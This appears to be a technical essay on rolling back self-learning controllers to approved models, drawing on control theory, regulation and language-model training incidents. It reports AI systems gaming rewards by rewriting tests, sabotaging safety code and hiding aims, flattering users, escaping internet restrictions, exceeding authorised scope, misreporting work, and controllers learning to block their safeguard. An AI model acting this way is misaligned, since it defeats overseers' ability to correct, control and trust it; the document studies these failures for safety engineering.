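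Some designs repeat the test for each new candidate. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. It then becomes the baseline for the next candidate. If the current policy's estimate is too low, a worse candidate could pass. Errors can also accumulate. If each of ten replacements has a 5 per cent chance of making the policy worse, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. Also comparing every candidate with the original approved model would limit the cumulative decline.

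### What to save with a model

A saved set of weights may behave differently when engineers load it into a system that has changed, so they also need to save the following.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Input processing | The model expects load as a fraction, but the software now supplies a percentage, so 0.85 arrives as 85 |
| Meaning of each action | "Normal" was 80 per cent of capacity at approval and is now 90 per cent |
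| Reward settings | Nobody can tell which penalty produced the stored value estimates |
| Value estimates, replay buffer and optimiser state | The model can run, but it can't resume learning from the same point |
| Safeguard thresholds | The alarm suits a different model, so it sounds constantly or never |
| Software and hardware versions | The weights fail to load or give slightly different outputs |
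| Test results and conditions | The safeguard can't judge whether the approval still applies |

The optimiser state consists mainly of running averages that many training methods use to set the size and direction of each update. If engineers restore old weights but keep the latest averages, the first updates may push the model back towards the fault.

Reward settings are an exception to the rule of restoring everything. Engineers should keep a record of the old penalty but install the corrected one before learning resumes.

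Drafts from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, include several of these items in a model's record, such as its version and the contexts in which it was trained and should run. A related 3GPP draft requires a retrained version to keep the same types of input and output data. That check is useful but would miss the error in the table's first row, because a fraction and a percentage can both be decimal numbers.

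### Carrying out the reversion

With an approved set in place, the safeguard and its engineers can revert in this order:

1. Hand control to the fallback policy, which on the link is cautious loading.
2. Stop learning and quarantine the suspect model. Keep its weights and logs for the investigation, but make sure that no site can load it.
3. Check which approved models suit present conditions.
4. Choose one of them.
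5. Restore the equipment or service under control to a state that the chosen model can handle.
6. Start the model with learning off, check the results and keep the fallback ready.

In step 4, the newest model is the most likely to contain the fault, even though it best fits recent traffic. A high lower bound is a better guide than a high estimate, so a model with an estimate of 82 and a lower bound of 79 is a safer choice than one with an estimate of 84 and a lower bound of 72.

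Step 5 is easy to forget. By the time a problem is detected, hours of aggressive loading may have filled the queues and led neighbouring controllers to change their routes, leaving the network in a state that the approved model's trial didn't cover. Engineers may have to drain the queues and reset the routes before they switch to that model. They should reverse only the changes that the AI controller made or caused, because restoring an entire earlier configuration could also undo a colleague's work, such as connecting a new customer. This requires a log of who changed what. In an article about AI agents that help to make network changes, GÉANT (2026), which runs Europe's research network, recommends checking the resulting state after each change and keeping a rollback available in case the check fails. Engineers should take the same precautions when the change is itself a rollback.

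### Choosing among candidates while the system runs

Control engineers have long worked on steps 3 and 4 under the name *supervisory control*. A supervisor has several candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the system. It uses every model to predict the next measurement and tracks the errors. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, combines the latest error with older ones in a monitoring signal, which usually takes this form:

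Jᵢ(t) = α · εᵢ(t)² + β · Σₖ e^(−λ(t−k)) · εᵢ(k)²

Here εᵢ(t) is model i's prediction error at time t. The supervisor picks the controller whose model has the smallest signal. A large α relative to β, or a large λ, makes the supervisor react quickly but lets a brief disturbance trigger a needless switch. Two common precautions are to require a minimum improvement before switching and to impose a *dwell time*, a minimum time to keep each controller.

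Suppose the link's approved set contains normal loading for mild weather and cautious loading for hot weather. In hot weather, normal loading would cause 0.01 overloads a minute. While the link runs at normal loading, the supervisor can use the overload count to tell which model is right. Cautious loading causes no overloads in either kind of weather, so after switching to it, the supervisor can't tell from the count when the heat has passed. The supervisor could try normal loading for an occasional minute, losing an average of 5 points each time while the heat lasts, or the operator could install a thermometer.

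Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, deal with the same lack of information by adding a small random signal to the controller's output. They study linear systems that some candidates would make unstable. Their supervisor runs each candidate for a fixed period and gives it a point only if the system looks stable and the measurements fit that candidate's model. It then favours candidates with high average scores but still retries those with few trials. For N candidates, the guaranteed search time grows in proportion to N log² N. Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies it by about 40, compared with 100 for their earlier method. The guarantee requires the true system to be one of the N models. A single good trial is also weak evidence that a controller is stable, because the stability check may miss an unstable one in up to three trials out of five.

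### Discarding candidates that the data contradict

A supervisor can also rule out candidates without modelling the system. In *unfalsified control*, each candidate has a standard it should meet, and the supervisor discards it if measurements show that it doesn't. The remaining candidates have not been shown to fail, but they have not been proven to meet their standards either.

The standard for the approved model on the link is fewer than 0.005 overloads a minute. A model at exactly that rate would cause seven or more overloads in 598 minutes only about 3 per cent of the time, so seven or more are good grounds for discarding a model. Zero overloads in that time are good grounds for approving it, and one to six are not enough to decide either way.

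A supervisor may be able to rule out a controller without running it. *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) describes a supervisor for a small boat with three controllers, one each for travelling, holding position and reversing. The supervisor simulates all three and picks the one with the lowest running total of a measure that rises as a controller approaches instability. This method is only as reliable as the simulation. On the link, the supervisor can't tell from records of aggressive loading how often normal loading would have caused an overload, so it has to use normal loading to test it.

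Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, combine pruning with a search for the best performer. They discard the active controller as soon as the system's state x, measured as a distance from its target, breaks this limit:

‖x(k)‖ ≤ κρᵏ · ‖x(0)‖ + βw

Here k is the number of steps since the controller took over, w is the largest possible disturbance, and κ, ρ and β describe how quickly a good controller should bring the system back. Suppose the controller takes over with a backlog of 100 requests, κ is 2, ρ is 0.9 and βw is 20. After ten steps the limit is 2 × 0.35 × 100 + 20, or about 90, so a controller with a backlog of 95 is ruled out.

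Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which uses this rule, keeps the system stable if at least one candidate meets the standard. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm without the rule failed to stabilise the system even when most of its candidates were good. They also prove an upper bound on regret, which here means how much worse the algorithm performs in total than the best such candidate would if used throughout. One part of the bound grows with time T as T^(2/3), so the average regret per step shrinks. Another part can grow exponentially with the number of bad candidates, because each failed trial may leave the system in a worse state for the next. This gives operators a strong reason to test candidates before adding them to the set.

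### When every candidate is sound

If engineers have already excluded destabilising controllers, the supervisor can do better. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) assumes that every candidate is stable and that the supervisor knows how the system responds to each action. After each step, the supervisor infers the disturbance and calculates the cost each candidate would have incurred, including those that didn't run. It then gives each candidate a selection probability proportional to exp(−η × total cost so far), where η sets how strongly past costs count. Regret grows in proportion to √(T log N) for T steps and N candidates, so running four times as long only doubles it.

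Switching can destabilise a system even when every controller is stable on its own, because a controller may let the state grow briefly before bringing it down. With κ at 2 and ρ at 0.9, the guarantee lets the state double straight after a switch. If the supervisor switches every three steps, the limit on the state's initial size grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 each time, or more than fortyfold after ten switches. To prevent this, Nakamura and colleagues require a dwell time of more than

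log κ / log(1/ρ)

which here means at least seven steps. An operator whose safeguard alternates between two approved models should therefore set a minimum time between switches, except for a switch to the fallback in an emergency.

These methods can't supply a good controller if the set doesn't contain one. Li and colleagues' algorithm stops when it has discarded every candidate. Sun and Jadbabaie's algorithm commits to the candidate it has used most, which may be a poor one if the true system is not among the models. The safeguard needs a fallback policy that the pruning rule cannot remove, and another plan in case that policy also fails. If even cautious loading overloaded the link, the safeguard would have to divert the traffic and call an engineer.

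### Models that have gone out of date

A model is approved based on its performance on the day of the test. Suppose traffic has become burstier since then. The approved model no longer learns, so it now overloads the link more often, while the faulty controller has kept adapting and still causes 0.01 overloads a minute. If the approved model causes p overloads a minute, it is worth 85 − 2,000p points a minute, compared with 75 for the faulty controller.

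| Approved model's overload rate | Value per minute | Result of reverting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83 | Gains 8 points |
| 0.005 | 75 | Makes no difference |
| 0.0065 | 72 | Loses 3 points, but still beats cautious loading |
| 0.0075 | 70 | Loses 5 points and equals cautious loading |

Above a rate of 0.005, reverting makes the average result worse. The operator may still accept this loss for a short time to get a predictable model while engineers investigate, but it should do so knowingly.

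Approvals should therefore expire. Renewing an approval means letting the model control the link for a while, because a model that only suggests actions in the background causes no overloads to count. Renewing five models at 598 minutes each takes about two days. A smaller set takes less time to keep current but is less likely to include a model that suits an unusual day.

### Faults older than the checkpoint

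On the link, the lower alarm threshold takes about eight hours to detect aggressive loading. If the controller saves a checkpoint every hour, the latest eight will usually contain the fault. The last time the CUSUM test's running total was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the overload rate rose. Engineers should revert to a checkpoint from before that time, because the controller's value estimates went wrong before its behaviour did. Keeping hourly copies for a day, daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year gives them a year of history in only 66 files.

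Some faults are in every saved model. The penalty of 500 was there from the start, so every checkpoint's value estimates are based on the wrong penalty. Other faults appear only in rare conditions, so a trial can easily miss them. If a model misbehaves during one minute each month, a ten-hour trial has about a 1.4 per cent chance of including that minute. A model approved long ago will not have faults introduced since then, but it may have an older one that nobody has noticed.

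### Traits that pass through data

A quarantined model can still affect its replacement through the data it produced. A replacement trained to imitate the faulty controller's log will learn to load the link aggressively. Engineers could delete the records of aggressive loading, but research on language models suggests that even harmless-looking data from a model may pass on its tendencies.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect *subliminal learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only when it shared the teacher's base model.

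Later experiments tested habits that matter more for safety. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained an agent to delete files and accounts when gentler actions would do. They had it perform safe tasks, discarded every record that mentioned deletion, and trained a student model on the rest. In ambiguous situations, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent between training runs. Part of the increase came from training in general, because students of a teacher without the habit also became more destructive. That part disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the part due to the habit remained.

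*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model that cheated in every game of chess against a computer. Students trained only on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The team also transferred a hidden rule, to answer in French when a prompt contains a woman's name, although the students followed it only 23.5 per cent of the time. In another task, the transfer worked when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word, but not when it learned from the words themselves.

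There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on giving the student the same instructions in testing as in training. One student trained to prefer wolves named them 50.4 per cent of the time with matching instructions and 12.9 per cent with none, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different base models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), one model family, Ministral, showed essentially no effect.

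Dang and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA, as did Dubiński and colleagues, so their results don't refute Nief and colleagues. But Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, which is more like a link controller than a language model is. None of these experiments involved a network controller, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

The precautions take little effort, so they are worth taking anyway. Engineers can label every record with the model that produced it, and train the replacement from a different starting point rather than from the faulty model's weights. They should not train it to copy the faulty model's choices or probabilities. They can still use the measured results of those choices, such as recorded overloads, because these come from the link. Filtering is a weaker defence. Dang and colleagues found that neither a keyword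 filter nor an AI auditor prevented the transfer. A method covered in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares several datasets for the same task. It works only if a minority of the datasets carry the trait, and it prevents the student from showing the trait but not from learning it.

### One approved set for many sites

An operator with 200 similar links will probably want to test one model and use it everywhere. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden weakness that makes its link fail in a heatwave. With 200 independently developed models, about two links fail on average, and their neighbours can take over the traffic. With one shared model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 200 links fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but the operator can recover from two at once much more easily than from 200.

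Reverting can also cause problems at many sites at once. If 200 safeguards respond to the same heatwave by restoring the same model within a minute, they shift traffic across the whole network simultaneously. Staggering the reversions avoids this, as long as each site runs its fallback while it waits. The operator should also keep at least two approved models trained on different data, since models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes.

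### Pre-approval in mobile networks

In mobile networks, one device often runs a model while another decides whether to withdraw it. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, a specification for 5G networks, covers AI models that run on a phone. The phone reports to the base station which AI functions suit current conditions. If an active function becomes unsuitable, the phone reports this but doesn't switch the function off itself. The base station should then deactivate or release it.

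The base station also makes decisions based on the model's performance. According to 3GPP, it can ask the phone for either raw measurements or calculated performance figures. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, explain the trade-off for a model that predicts the state of the radio channel a few milliseconds ahead. The phone can send its predictions and the true values, which lets the base station check the model itself but uses the most radio capacity. Alternatively, the phone can check the model and set a single warning bit after several poor results in a row, which uses little capacity but makes the base station rely on the phone's assessment.

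Huang and colleagues list three responses to the warning: a small update to the model, a return to an earlier model, or a return to conventional reporting without AI. Reversion is relatively easy in this case because conventional reporting is mature and always available. Nokia's *Rel-19 pCR TR28.858 Add use case and requirements for ML fallback management* (2024), a proposal to 3GPP, adds the more limited option of switching off the AI only in certain cells or areas. An operator with many links could do the same and keep a model running where it still works well.

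### Pre-approval in regulation

Regulators face a similar problem when a product changes after approval. In the United States, a law of December 2022 allows makers of medical devices to have future changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on such plans for AI on 18 August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks.

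The text FDA published in December 2024 covers devices that update themselves automatically. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in a plan beforehand and tests with data not used in training, generally from different sites. When another maker seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with such a plan, the new device is compared with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This fixed reference point prevents a series of small changes from gradually lowering the standard, which can happen when each model is compared only with its predecessor.

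The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning in service. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, this rule could matter to network operators, because the high-risk category includes safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure.

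Both regimes are better suited to returning to a listed model than to changing the reward in an emergency. The maker of an insulin pump can list the approved models in its plan, with each model's trigger and the test that model passed. The plan could also include a range of penalties for low blood sugar, with a test for any value in that range. But if an accident reveals a harm that the reward function leaves out, the plan will probably not cover a new reward formula. The maker would then have to run an approved model or a fallback while it sought permission for the correction.

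## What language-model developers did when training went wrong

Companies that train large language models have also had to withdraw a model or correct a reward after finding a problem, but their experience is an imperfect guide to a network controller. A language model does most of its learning before release, so customers use the same version until the company replaces it, whereas the controller on the invented link can get worse from one hour to the next. At these companies, people decide when to intervene and may take days, while a safeguard would act automatically. A chatbot also has no overload counter, so the company must first decide what counts as harm.

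Language models learn in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

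The update combined several changes, which OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains the fault more simply, as the update's excessive reliance on short-term feedback.

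Invented numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w) · 1 − w · 3 = 1 − 4w

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the frank answer from 0.2 points ahead to 0.2 points behind, so this small change in weight reverses what the model learns.

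OpenAI's trial with users could not catch the flattery. Before a launch, the company gives the new model to a small group and looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in a trial for the same reason that they rate it highly in training data. An alarm on the link that used the controller's own score would fail in the same way. The other automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

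By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It worked on the reward afterwards, saying it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

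The rollback had two advantages that an operator can't count on. The earlier version had been in public use only days before, so it was unlikely to be out of date. The rollback also undid every change in the update at once, so OpenAI did not need to know which one had caused the problem. But undoing them all together makes it hard to tell how much the new reward signal mattered. The update had also changed the training data and the use of memory, and OpenAI published no measurement of flattery before and after.

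OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial figures look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch checks and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. Engineers approving a link controller could similarly let an experienced operator veto a model that passes every numerical test.

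### Misbehaviour beyond the original fault

A faulty reward may teach a model more than the one bad habit it rewards. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of this, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training on synthetic documents. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success.

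The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to look well behaved while hiding its real aims.

The team tried several remedies. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. After ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Training on a more varied set of safety tasks worked better. Another remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, kept the reward the same but changed the instructions to tell the model during training that cheating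 was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Inoculation has no obvious counterpart on the link, because the controller there reads traffic levels and gets no instructions. The result for ordinary safety training is more useful. A corrected reward may improve behaviour only in conditions like those of the retraining, so engineers should test a corrected controller in conditions that the retraining left out. The percentages don't predict how other systems will behave, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks would work.

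### Repairing a model that has learned to cheat

If a company discovers the fault late, it may not want to throw away everything the model has learned since. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to remove the bad part of what training taught. They assume that engineers can't see the original reward but can still get answers from two models, one from before the reinforcement learning (π₀) and one from after it (π_E). They infer a reward from the difference:

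R(x, τ) = log[ π_E(τ|x) / π₀(τ|x) ] + a term that depends only on x

Here x is the prompt and τ is an answer. If training raised the probability of a long-winded answer from 1 to 4 per cent, its inferred reward is about 1.4 (ln 4) higher than that of an answer whose probability stayed the same. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the later model's answer from a group of five, where the other four come from the earlier model. They use the network's score as the reward instead of computing this ratio.

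Next they split the score into a sum of many small features, such as needless caveats or stock phrases of refusal. They flag a feature as a hack if it raises the score on known examples of cheating and does so by more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. The flagged features make up R_hack and the rest make up R_clean. Four repairs follow, each of which starts from the faulty model:

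- train on R_clean alone;
- train on R_clean − η · R_hack, which penalises the hacks;
- train on R_clean with a cap on R_hack, using a multiplier that adjusts itself;
- let the model write several answers to each prompt, keep the best under the second formula, and train the model to imitate those.

The table shows the results alongside those of a KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far a model departs from an earlier one. The scores come from a test with a known true reward, and the refusal figures come from a separate test of excessive caution. The faulty score is the true score plus the gap between the two that Beigi and colleagues report.

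| Training | True score | Faulty score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward, no repair | 3.52 | 5.38 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 5.20 | 18.2% |
| Clean reward only | 4.21 | 4.83 | 10.8% |
| Hacks penalised | 4.38 | 4.79 | 8.2% |
| Hacks capped | 4.35 | 4.80 | 8.8% |
| Imitation of best answers | 4.12 | 4.83 | 11.5% |

Every repair lowers the score on the old, faulty reward, and the best repair lowers it most, so an engineer who judged the repairs by that reward would reject them all. Imitation gives about 70 per cent of the largest gain in true score for half the computation, but it trains the model on its own output, which may carry hidden traits.

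The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so somebody must already know what the cheating looks like. It also needs the earlier model, which is a reason to keep old checkpoints even if nobody intends to run them again.

Beigi and colleagues did not test a rollback, but another of their experiments suggests what it might lose. A model's score on the reward in use rose from 2.15 before reinforcement learning to 4.55 after it. Returning to the starting model would give up the whole gain, including any part that was real. However, these tests used another reward model's score as the "true" reward, and the models were small by current standards, so the size of the benefit could differ a good deal elsewhere.

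### Cheating that stopped and came back

Bad behaviour can fall while its cause remains. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and one that also passed every test earned another 3. The models could rewrite the tests, though the researchers never suggested it.

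Both models went through the same stages in each of five repeated runs. For roughly the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, and their own programs failed those checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests printed a message and checked nothing, and cheating became their main behavior. A safeguard that measured cheating at step 20 would have shown a recovery.

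Wu and Tang traced the relapse to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never relapsed, but Llama, the weaker programmer, still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models relapsed sooner. So a correction that only makes cheating less rewarding may not last if the controller can't earn much reward by behaving well. The link doesn't have this problem, because normal loading earns nearly as much reward as aggressive loading, even under the faulty reward.

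Their remedy changes the reward during training. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies taking shortcuts, and they cut the reward of any answer that shows more of it than the average answer:

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z)) if z > 0

Here z is how far the answer's shortcut score lies above average, in standard deviations, and σ is a curve that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. With α at 1, a successful cheat worth 3.5 points with z at 1 still scores 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α at 2, the same cheat scores −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini cheated in 84 per cent of cases when α was 1 but in 25 per cent when it was 2. An overload penalty of less than 1,111 points on the link is likewise too small to remove the incentive.

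Wu and Tang trained the same models with the loophole closed. An engineer would get the same result by restoring the model from before training, fixing the tests and starting again, so the experiment also allows a rough comparison of a changed reward with a rollback.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheats | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama: cheats | Llama: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, reward unchanged | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
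| Loophole open, AI judge penalises cheating | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Loophole open, shortcut score cuts reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers measured cheating with the tests open to rewriting, and honest solving with the tests locked.

The shortcut penalty recovers 77 per cent of Phi-4-mini's lost ability to solve problems and 65 per cent of Llama's, but it still leaves eight to ten times as much cheating as closing the loophole does. A rollback that left the loophole open would lead back to the results in the top row, much as restoring the link's approved model under the old penalty leads back to aggressive loading. Starting again requires a full training run, here 200 steps of 256 answers each, or 51,200 answers. This takes little compute for a small model but a great deal for a large one.

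These penalties applied from the first training step, so the table can't show whether they would work on a model that already cheats. Wu and Tang also point out that stopping the model from editing its tests is usually simpler in real systems.

### Predicting when cheating takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, cite an August 2026 statement by Anthropic for reports that loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. They therefore try to forecast, before training starts, the first step at which at least half of the model's answers will exploit a loophole.

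For each training problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat, or do something else. It draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and then updates them:

new probabilities ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

S stands for the current probabilities and B for the batch. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and β adds new ones, including some that spread from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues fitted both factors to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used them to forecast runs of one with 4 billion.

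Across eight new training plans, the simulator's estimate of the median time at which cheating took over had a typical error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan had an error of 23.5 per cent, because takeover times vary so much from run to run. The simulator was barely better than five real runs at estimating a more cautious figure, the time by which a fifth of runs go wrong. How often a model cheated at the start was a poor predictor of when cheating would take over.

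The researchers then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. Four orders that did well in the simulator delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make the takeover happen sooner. This fits the same explanation as Wu and Tang's result that easier problems helped, because an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until the end, when there are few correct answers to compete with cheating.

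Engineers could use the delay to save a checkpoint and run thorough tests well before the predicted takeover. The forecast covers only kinds of cheating that a detector can recognise, and SimHack offers no way to repair a model afterwards.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two reasons. In July, its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, another AI company, and in August it found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of severe cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

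The response came in stages, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe.

| What OpenAI stopped | What continued or came back first | What had to happen before the rest resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | A limited, more secure way to execute code | A separate review of each kind of work |
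| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Other research and work on customer products | Stronger isolation, attacks by the company's own testers, wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that the models behave as intended |

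OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first. After a failure, a network operator might similarly restore the test systems before the learning controller, since engineers need the test systems to judge whether the controller is fit to return.

OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for the evidence about behaviour, but its rule for stopping future runs is more exact. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On the link, a similar rule would impose cautious loading whenever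 engineers could not explain an alarm in time.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. It also says that rebuilding its research environments caused great cost and delay, but gives no total. Forlini cites an estimate by outside experts of 4 to 15 million dollars, which covers only the computing used to investigate the July incident.

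Pausing a model stops the harm but doesn't correct the model's behaviour, so OpenAI also changed its training. It improved its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and it trained its models to be more honest about their own actions. By 1 September it had encouraging results. In one evaluation, OpenAI checked whether models given its hardest hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra is a different model, and OpenAI had also altered its earlier training and made its grading more consistent, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reward.

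OpenAI also added checks for GPT-6 Astra, the version it later released. The company now requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it, and it encrypts checkpoints. A controller's approved models need similar protection, because rolling back to a compromised copy would be unsafe.

The new controls did not prevent another pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI again stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. Training resumed once OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This time OpenAI put a tighter limit on the models' actions before restarting, and that limit works whether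 or not a model has learned to follow the rule.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

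The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain called that fault "model laziness" in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The improvement may be connected to the safety problem, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to use a tool or permission that it should not. If so, a reward for persistence needs a matching penalty for exceeding instructions. None of these reports describes how OpenAI had set the reward, so this is a guess.

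Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which remained the current model. Refusing to add a new model to the approved set is the mildest form of reverting to an approved model. It works only if the tests come before release. If a controller learns in service, engineers have to create a point at which to test what it has learned before it takes effect, for example by letting a copy learn and installing the copy only after it passes.

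OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On a test of multi-step professional work, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Holding back one version therefore delayed the product's improvement by some weeks but did not prevent it.

OpenAI had no control group for any of these decisions, so the cases can't show which intervention works better, or whether a milder response would have been enough. They do give a sense of how long each one takes. OpenAI already had an acceptable version of GPT-4o and completed its rollback in about a day. It took nearly two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra with a model it was willing to release.

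## Controllers with a reason to prevent or provoke the intervention

OpenAI's staff decided when to roll back GPT-4o, and the model had no part in it. But a controller that learns while in use can affect when its safeguard intervenes, because the safeguard reacts to what the controller does. If interventions lower its reward, the controller may learn by trial and error to prevent them rather than stop the behaviour that causes them.

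Under the faulty reward on the invented link, switching from aggressive to normal loading lowers the controller's score by 5.5 points a minute, and switching to cautious loading lowers it by 20. A harsher conservative reward therefore gives the controller more reason to avoid the switch. A controller can also have a reason to provoke the intervention, as with the load balancer that could improve its score by triggering its fallback.

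### When the incentive matters

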